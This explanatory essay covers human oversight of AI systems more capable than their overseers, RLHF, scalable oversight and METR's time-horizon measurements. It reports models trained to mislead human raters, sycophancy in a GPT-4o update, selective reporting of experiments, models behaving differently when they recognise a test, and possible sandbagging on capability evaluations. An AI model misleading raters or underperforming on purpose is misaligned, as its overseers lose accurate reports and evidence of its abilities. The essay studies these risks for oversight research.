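# Overseeing automated systems that outperform people at reasoning, planning and learning

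## What does overseeing a more capable system involve?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do to keep an automated system's results safe and fit for use. They watch what the system does, decide whether the result is good enough, and step in when it is not. Aviation, nuclear power and industrial production have depended on such work for decades, and the European Union's AI Act now requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. Oversight is easiest to justify when the overseer (the person, team or weaker system responsible for judging and correcting the work) is at least as good at the job as the system being overseen.

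AI systems now do a good deal of programming, mathematics and data analysis better than many of the people responsible for the results. Companies build these systems to improve on human performance, then rely on humans to monitor them, which is nearly circular. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price call this a tautological challenge, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes up their description. But people can sometimes judge work they couldn't do themselves, as a diner who cannot cook can still send back a burnt steak. Whether people can manage a more skilled system therefore depends on what they have to do.

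Suppose a firm that sells weather forecasts to farmers wants its forecasting program to run faster. It gives the job to an agent, an AI system that takes many actions with tools, such as running code, to finish a task. By the next morning, the agent has rewritten 30,000 lines of code in 400 files. It has also attached a one-page report of experiments it designed and ran itself, in which a faster way of calculating cloud cover gave forecasts as accurate as the old method's. One of the firm's engineers must decide whether to use the code and the new method.

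### The four acts of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a control loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, watch the effect and repeat. It also separates real-time oversight, which halts or overrides a single output, from slower systemic oversight, which retrains the system or redesigns the work around it. If we combine assessment with decision and split intervention by time scale, oversight involves four acts: seeing, judging, intervening and correcting.

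Seeing means finding out what the system did. The engineer needs the list of changed lines, the record of commands the agent ran, and every experiment, including those the one-page finding leaves out. If the agent tried twenty versions of the cloud test and reported only the one that worked, the engineer can't tell from the page alone. Judging means deciding whether the new code is sound and whether the finding is true. Intervening means refusing the change, stopping the agent midway or restoring the old program, which requires the authority and a working means to do so. As *Law at the Speed of AI* points out, monitoring identifies problems without preventing them. Correcting means changing the system or the process so that the fault does not come back. The firm might retrain the agent, demand the raw data behind every future finding, or keep some kinds of work for people.

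A more capable system does not defeat all four at once. If the agent is only faster than the engineer and is allowed to deploy code on its own, intervention fails first, because farmers have the new forecasts before she has opened a file. Her judgement may be good but too late. If the agent has to wait for her approval, its speed does not cause this problem, although a queue of waiting work puts pressure on her to approve it without checking carefully.

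A large volume of work limits how much of it an overseer can see. The reviewer could understand any one of the 400 files, but she cannot read them all by Friday, so she judges a sample. Her power to refuse work therefore protects the firm only from faults in that sample.

Superior skill causes a problem that is harder to notice, because it impairs the overseer's judgement while the other acts of oversight still appear to work. The engineer can read the whole cloud finding and has full authority to reject it, but cannot tell whether it is right. The firm will still record that a qualified person reviewed the work. Gaube and colleagues warn of this kind of arrangement, in which people hold responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Correction also suffers because it depends on judgement. An overseer who mistakes good work for bad will make the system worse by trying to fix it.

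### Judgements that accept work and judgements that train

A mistaken judgement does the most harm when it is used to train the system. When the engineer is only deciding which changes the firm accepts, a wrong verdict lets through one bad change or loses one good one. In training, verdicts become the reward, a score that the training process adjusts the system to raise. If the same mistake recurs in the verdicts, the system learns the behaviour that the mistake rewards, and every copy then behaves that way.

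A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and agents, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, which does not by itself make it follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's three-step remedy. First, forty contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. In the last step, the language model answered some 31,000 further requests without a person reviewing its answers. The reward model scored them instead, and training made the kinds of answer that scored well more likely.

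The method works well. Contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a model with 175 billion that was not. But the last step uses only a prediction of what the contractors would like, with no facts about which answers are good. If they tend to favour a confident tone, the reward model learns to score confidence highly, and the language model learns to sound confident. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. An earlier trial of the technique, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), found significant disagreement even between raters who understood the task the same way. It also warned against testing a model on the raters who trained it, because a good result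 shows only that the model fits their ratings, not whether the ratings capture anything that matters.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) calculates how much an imperfect judge can improve a system's output in a simple case. The system produces N drafts, and the judge picks the one it scores highest. If the judge's scores have correlation ρ with true quality, the expected improvement is ρ × E[max_N], where E[max_N] is the expected improvement from a perfect judge choosing among the same drafts. In a simulation with 4,096 drafts and ρ = 0.5, the imperfect judge achieved 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain. The formula assumes that the correlation holds even among the most extreme drafts, but training tends to break it by changing the drafts to suit the judge. The paper cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which true quality rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing.

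Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gets more cleaning done on days when it uses more bleach. If an office manager notices this and rewards the robot for using bleach, the robot pours bleach down the drain to earn more reward.

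When human raters replace the bleach meter, a system is rewarded for their approval, which it can win with work that only looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), named for the procedure just described, reinforcement learning from human feedback. They used two small models of 7 billion parameters, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each question, and ten programming students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. None of them knew whether the work came from before or after training. After training, approval of the programs was 14.3 percentage points higher, but their correctness had barely changed, and the share of mistaken verdicts on them had risen from 31.3% to 45.7%. On the reading questions,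 in one version of the training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

The models are tiny by current standards, and no person rated anything during training in the programming half of the study. The researchers had noticed that students checked programs with a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. It learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests people tend to write. This is good evidence that training can exploit a known human habit, but weaker evidence about how often ordinary commercial training does so.

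A milder failure occurred in commercial training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this, together with other changes, made the model flatter people and validate their doubts and anger. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the formal tests looked good and trial users liked it. Within about two days of the full release, staff had seen the problem in early usage and judged it unacceptable. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, began restoring the old version the next day, and later started adding tests for flattery to the release process. All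 four acts worked, though late, because anyone who looks for flattery can recognise it, unlike an error in cloud physics.

### The verification gap

Some work is much easier to check than to do. The verification gap is the difference between how hard it is to produce a piece of work and how hard it is to check it. A sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve and a minute to check, to borrow an example from Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The gap can also run the other way: Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, and that finding out whether it does people good would take years. (*Proof-Carrying Cognition* gives the term a different meaning: the lack, outside formal fields such as mathematical proof and program execution, of any check that is at once sound, cheap and resistant to gaming.)

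The forecasting agent delivered work of both sorts. Timing the program shows whether it runs faster. Checking that the new code behaves like the old is harder, but Wei observes that a thorough set of tests written beforehand lets reviewers do a quick run instead of a tedious read through the code. The cloud finding fills one page, but confirming it might take a season of weather. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), an answer's length is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check, since a brief answer can introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems at each stage of scientific work, finds them better at producing research papers and results than at verifying them, and cautions that fluent prose can conceal weak reasoning.

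### Too little attention and too little ability

Concern about overseeing such systems is older than the systems that now prompt it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised it in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He had in mind checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He thought a machine could escape human control through speed alone, even if it was no more intelligent than people. People might eventually understand everything the machine had done, but only long after the task was over, when it was too late for their criticism to be useful.

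Wiener also saw that an off switch does not solve the problem, because the operator may not learn in time that he should use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. In another of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output can stop the line whenever he likes, but goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that nobody wants the bottles. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere in time had better be quite sure beforehand of the purpose they put into the machine.

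In 2016, Amodei and colleagues framed this difficulty as a research problem, which they called scalable oversight. They were concerned with how much time supervision takes. The best measure of a cleaning robot's work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting it closely for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on each of thousands of training attempts, so training has to rely on signals that are quick to check, such as visible dirt. One of their proposals was to show the robot its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts while still grading it on all of them, which would push it to learn which quick signals predict the result of a close inspection. This approach assumes that a person who did spend the hours would judge correctly.

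That assumption can fail even when the overseer is more capable than the system. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, considers a strong overseer who rewards a weaker agent for each action. The agent has reason to do its honest best only if the reward is a good estimate of the action's real value, given what the agent itself can work out. For example, a brilliant professor may not know that a weak student copied an essay, even though the student does.

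Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, dropped the assumption. They took the term "scalable oversight" from the 2016 paper but defined the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". In their first experiment, people using an unreliable chat assistant did better than either the assistant or the people alone. The experiment was practice for a time when no expert could check the answers. Scalable oversight now usually refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable when the supervised system outperforms its supervisors.

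The 2016 definition concerns an overseer with too little attention to give, while the 2022 definition concerns one with too little ability, however much attention is available. A rough test is whether an extra month would help. It would let the forecasting engineer get through her 400 files, but it probably wouldn't improve her understanding of clouds. Sampling, better tests and easily obtained warning signals make better use of limited attention, but they do little for someone who would misjudge the work anyway. The people who misjudged answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment mostly lacked time rather than ability, since readers with no time limit had settled the right answers to the same reading questions. The distinction isn't sharp, because some overseers could gain the ability they lack if they had years to learn, as Wiener's remark about understanding machines too late implies.

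Both problems recur throughout the research and practice of oversight, often together. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that supervision scales badly when an agent acts faster than a person can review or works outside the reviewer's expertise. It is debatable which problem will become serious first. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output passes beyond expert understanding, and they point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. That order seems right for software at companies full of programmers, but it is less convincing where an organisation has no expert in the subject. More capable models can help with checking, as *Managing Verification Debt* acknowledges, but they can also produce more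 interconnected material and carry the work into fields that their overseers do not know. The forecasting agent did both in one night when it gave a team of programmers more code than they could read and a finding about clouds, a subject outside their field.

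## How is machine ability compared with human ability?

Before the forecasting firm gives its agent another job, its managers want to know whether the agent programs better than their engineers and whether it is competent in cloud physics. They need a capability evaluation, which measures what a system can do at its best. Testers give the system a fixed set of tasks and score the results by a rule they wrote beforehand. To compare the system with people, they also need people to attempt the same tasks, and the result depends heavily on which people do.

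METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests leading AI systems, once gave problems from its own software to outside contractors and to the engineers who maintain that software. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's hostile review of METR's methods, points out that the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. At those ratios, a maintainer would finish a contractor's five-hour task in about 17 minutes to an hour. An agent that took two hours would be faster than the contractor but slower than the maintainer, though both are skilled professionals.

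Time, tools and incentives also affect the comparison. The students who misjudged programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment might have caught more faults if they had been given a day for each program. METR paid its contractors $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for quick and successful work, and Witkin objects that hourly pay rewards people for being slow. The choice of tasks matters as well, since a system can beat experts at tidy programming problems and still be of little use on the messy ones engineers usually work on. Anyone claiming that a system "outperforms humans" should therefore specify which people it was compared with, the conditions they worked under and the kind of work the tasks represent.

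### Getting a system's best performance

Testing the system takes as much care as testing the people it is compared with. A language model only produces text, so to do a job it needs a scaffold, a program that runs its commands and returns the results. A poor scaffold can make a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation means trying to get a system's best performance in a test, through prompts, tools, computing time or training.

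METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff test a new model. They first use a small practice set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Afterwards they check whether its token budget was large enough, and reviewers look for reward hacking.

Testers can show what a system can do much more easily than what it cannot do. A genuine success shows that the system can do the task under the test conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the task might be faulty or the system might have succeeded with a different prompt, a longer run or a better tool, and testers can rule out only the explanations they think of.

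Successes need checking too, because the scoring rule may be too lenient. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding about SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of software repairs. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs by recent agents that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

### The time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is how long the task takes skilled humans. To measure it, METR times people, most of them professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience, who get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is.

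AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of human time, a scale on which going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. METR (2026), in a note by Alexander Barry on modelling assumptions, gives a formula for the curve that simplifies to:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

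horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a β of 0.5. Then 1/β is 2, and the 80% horizon is 8 hours × (1/4)², or 30 minutes. With a β of 1, the 80% horizon would be two hours. An overseer told only that a system has an eight-hour horizon cannot tell these cases apart, although on half-hour tasks the system with the shallower curve fails one time in five and the other about one time in seventeen.

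The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. An agent's chance of success also varies widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent again after it fails therefore often does not help.

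### How far the numbers can be trusted

Much of the criticism concerns the data on how long people take to complete the tasks. Witkin estimates that METR's original study had about three successful timings per task, mostly from people in METR employees' professional network. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks that METR puts at eight hours or more have measured human times. METR relies on estimates for the others, and Barry's analysis suggests that a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four.

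Contractors who have never seen a piece of software take longer than people who work on it every day, which makes tasks look longer than they are. But METR leaves out failed human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter, since someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised AI systems' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

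The growth rate changed much less. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10%. This makes sense if the errors are similar across tasks. If every human time were twice the true value, horizons of two and four hours would really be one and two hours, which is still a doubling.

Witkin doubts that the errors are alike. Specialists might do the long tasks far faster than contractors but the short ones only slightly faster, in which case horizons have grown more slowly than METR's chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such bias, whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. In a note on limitations, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, acknowledges that consistent errors in the lengths of long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025 (METR, 2026). The growth rate is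 still better supported than any single horizon, but the evidence for it is weakest for the longest tasks, which are the ones that matter for the newest systems.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption. They used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI and how that difficulty varied with human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

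Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on tasks not used for fitting better than the old curves did. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest systems the old and new curves nearly coincide. The correction therefore changes estimates for GPT-4-era systems more than for current ones. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may flatten again or rise more sharply on tasks longer than the present ones.

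With recent systems, a few failures on very easy tasks can distort the result, because the logistic curve flattens to fit them and this raises the 50% horizon. Barry showed this by changing the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Using other reasonable curves also tended to raise the 80% horizons of recent systems, by up to 100%. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues the opposite, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Until analysts agree on the direction of the error, an overseer shouldn't rely on an 80% horizon to decide which tasks are safe to hand over.

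A fixed success rate also doesn't account for how often people fail. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which an AI system is still more reliable than METR's contractors. A follow-up, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, uses this measure and gets the figure in its title, which is about 845,000 years. If well-motivated people did about twice as well as the contractors on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude 4.5 Opus would be 35.9 minutes. The horizon is the point where the human and AI success curves cross, so when the curves are close together, a small change in one moves it a long way. The author concludes that METR needs better human baselines.

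METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says he doesn't know whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He also warns that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Measuring a horizon at 99% success would take about 300 varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them.

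### Uneven abilities

A time horizon measured on programming tasks can also be a very poor estimate for other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter. He estimates that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

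Human time is also a weaker guide to difficulty in some fields. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer work, 76.3% of the tasks that take a skilled user more than two hours were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of those that take under 30 minutes, partly because agents had trouble with what was on the screen. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits horizons to a collection of mathematical programming problems. It treats the horizons as summaries of performance on one benchmark, and as dependent on the choice of human baseline.

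Researchers call such uneven profiles jagged. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure them. For each task, they calculate a z-score, which is the number of human standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) that the system's score is above or below the human average. They cap the z-scores, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score can't outweigh the others. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a system's z-scores across all the tasks.

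In one worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics contest on which people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so its z-score was 1.99. It scored 41% on a set of visual puzzles on which people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, for a z-score of −1.02. Its index for the two tasks was 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47 and a lower index of 0.91, mainly because it did much better on the puzzles.

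The index measures only how uneven a system is. A system would score zero if it were better than people by the same large margin at everything, or worse by the same large margin at everything. Morris and colleagues' example also uses experts as the reference group for mathematics but people in general for the puzzles, and a different reference group could change the profile. An overseer will usually learn more from the separate z-scores than from the index. The forecasting engineer needs to know how good the agent is at cloud physics, which she can't infer from a high score in programming.

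Models currently seem weak at work that calls for judgement. METR's latest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include tasks without a simple right answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it harder to train models for such work because no program can check the answers.

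Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google released on how they use AI in their own research. At 80% success, the time horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the benchmark figures from a general index of AI capability rather than from direct tests on METR's tasks, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the tidiness of benchmark tasks greatly affects the results.

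### When the tests run out

Testers can locate the limit of a system's ability only if the system fails some of their tasks. If it passes nearly everything, the fitted curve may not fall to 50% within the range of the tasks, and the horizon must be extrapolated. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, even 31 were too few for a precise estimate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

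The next month, METR (2026) published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. To get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, METR's staff ran it on 38 of their hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a separate, more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. But it did not fail often enough for METR to set an upper bound.

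METR had to argue from other evidence. The results were consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, and a little information from Anthropic supported this reading. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks, and said that a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. The conclusion is reasonable, but it rests partly on an assumption of steady progress and on evidence that outsiders could not examine. It is also much weaker than a test result showing that a system tried a class of tasks and clearly could not do them.

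Writing harder tasks is an obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. At the rates METR paid, timing three people on a single 30-hour task would cost $4,500 to $9,000 before bonuses, even if all three succeeded. Measuring a 99% horizon around the eight-hour mark, with three timings for each of Kwa's 300 tasks, would cost $360,000 to $720,000 in hourly pay alone. Someone would also have to write and test the tasks.

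An alternative is to measure how much a system helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program that trains a language model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This method doesn't require a task that the AI fails, so it can remain useful as models improve. But the pilot covered only one task and didn't test how either model compares with an unaided expert.

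### Systems that recognise tests

All these methods depend on a system behaving in a test much as it would elsewhere. METR's *Notes* reports a November 2026 study in which AI agents examined 36 tests of capability and 19 of alignment, meaning whether a system behaves as its developers intend. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish capability tests from alignment tests, often because the setting looked fake.

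A model's recognition that it is being tested can accompany changes in its behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) examined the written reasoning of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on one set of test requests. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning described a test of its skill than when it described a test of its limits. Ivanov's forum thread quotes an Anthropic system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, on an experiment that suppressed one of a model's internal signals that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved moderately more in the company's audits.

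These two experiments test how systems behave, not whether they hide abilities. But a system that can recognise a capability test could also deliberately underperform on it, and its failures would then look like real limits. This would most weaken claims about what a system cannot do, which were already harder to establish than claims about what it can do. Evaluators usually respond to a disappointing score by providing better tools and more computing time, but that would not help if the system was holding back.

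## Is wide superiority over people a near-term prospect?

The forecasting firm can oversee an agent that programs better than its engineers as long as its people are still better at something that matters, such as telling good cloud physics from bad, because they can then check the agent's work where it is weak. They would lose that option with an agent that outperformed skilled people at most intellectual work, and the managers want to know whether to plan for one in two years or in twenty. Benchmark results suggest the earlier date, but agents' performance in real jobs suggests a later one.

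### Reasoning, planning and learning in late 2026

AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had left open for decades. They now reason better than nearly everyone on problems where a proof or a working program shows whether the answer is correct. They can sometimes judge research too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.

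Long tasks test planning as well as reasoning. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand separate one-hour problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The best figure in March 2025 was about an hour. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

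The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives agents real freelance projects that clients paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent's work is still worse than a professional's on most projects, but a year earlier it was worse on nearly all of the projects.

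ARC-AGI-3 tests learning. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 as a set of small, game-like environments without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The 30-point difference shows how much a score can depend on the scaffold. Since people can solve all the environments, even a perfect score shows only that a model has caught up with them. Learning a small game is also very different from learning a job over a year, which none of these tests measures.

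### What a tenfold increase each year assumes

Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If d is the doubling time in months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, which is about 10 when d is 3.6. Small changes in d make a large difference over two years, as the table shows for a horizon that starts at 27 hours. For comparison, a working year is roughly 2,000 hours.

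| Doubling time | Growth per year | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original estimate) | 3.3 times | 89 hours | 290 hours |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 10 times | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 89 days (METR, January 2026, for progress since 2024) | 17 times | 460 hours | 8,000 hours |

The 89-day figure partly reflects the choice of tasks. METR had estimated 109 days, or about 3.6 months, for the same period on its older tasks. Its staff think the newer tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty and so followed a slightly different trend.

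The extrapolation assumes that whatever has driven recent growth will continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives a reason to doubt this. Developers had been using a small share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, so they could increase that share quickly by moving computing power from other uses. Once the share is large, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total supply. The post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no sign of that yet.

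Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three measures, where the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and another for all other models. The reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, but that test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and so supply the reward for training.

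The extrapolation also assumes that the step from 27 hours to 270 is no harder than the step from 2.7 to 27. That may not hold, because Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of human time were not equally hard for AI on the shorter tasks they studied. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times behind the newest horizons are mostly estimates. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas a project that takes a person seven weeks usually involves colleagues, changes of plan and a client whose requirements change.

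### Success rates in real work

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a November sequel with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents succeeded without assistance 46% of the time on delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

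Results varied widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

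A success rate of 46% on tasks of about three hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, roughly a twelfth of METR's best figure. Part of that gap may come from whose working time is used to measure the tasks. METR mostly times people from outside the project, and the maintainers in its small comparison were 5 to 18 times faster. If OpenAI's hours are those of researchers who know their projects well, one would expect a gap of about twelvefold. The rest may come from messier work and stricter judges. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

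Naam compares the two kinds of evidence at 80% success, where the gap is wider. His ratios imply a horizon in real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Faisal gives the same figure for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. Naam attributes the gap to the benchmarks' heavy use of clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% rose far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations predicted. He puts the extrapolated horizon for the best models of September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure.

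That last ratio is probably too high. METR's November measurement of up to 27 hours was at 50% success. With a slope β between 0.5 and 1 in METR's formula, a 27-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to only about 1.7 to 6.8 hours at 80%. Naam's comparison of matched models, which gave a ratio of 33 for OpenAI, fits within that range, but the 133-fold gap does not unless models outside METR's public sample were far ahead.

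Critics have also replied that the index behind Naam's extrapolations may not be the best measure, and that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be well ahead of the other two companies. They add that some delegated tasks are impossible. Research includes ideas that don't work and requests for data that nobody has. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the same two slopes, that would shrink the measured 80% horizon to between a quarter and a sixteenth of its length on feasible tasks. The 50% horizon would shrink only to between 70% and 50% of its length. Nobody outside the companies knows the share of impossible tasks, so the 80% figures from real work deserve little weight. The twelvefold gap at 50% is harder to attribute to impossible tasks.

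Task selection is harder to assess because it could bias the figures in either direction. As researchers trust agents more, they will give them harder work, which would make progress look slower than it is. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were doing this. But people also learn which jobs an agent tends to get right and stop delegating the others, which would make progress look faster than it is.

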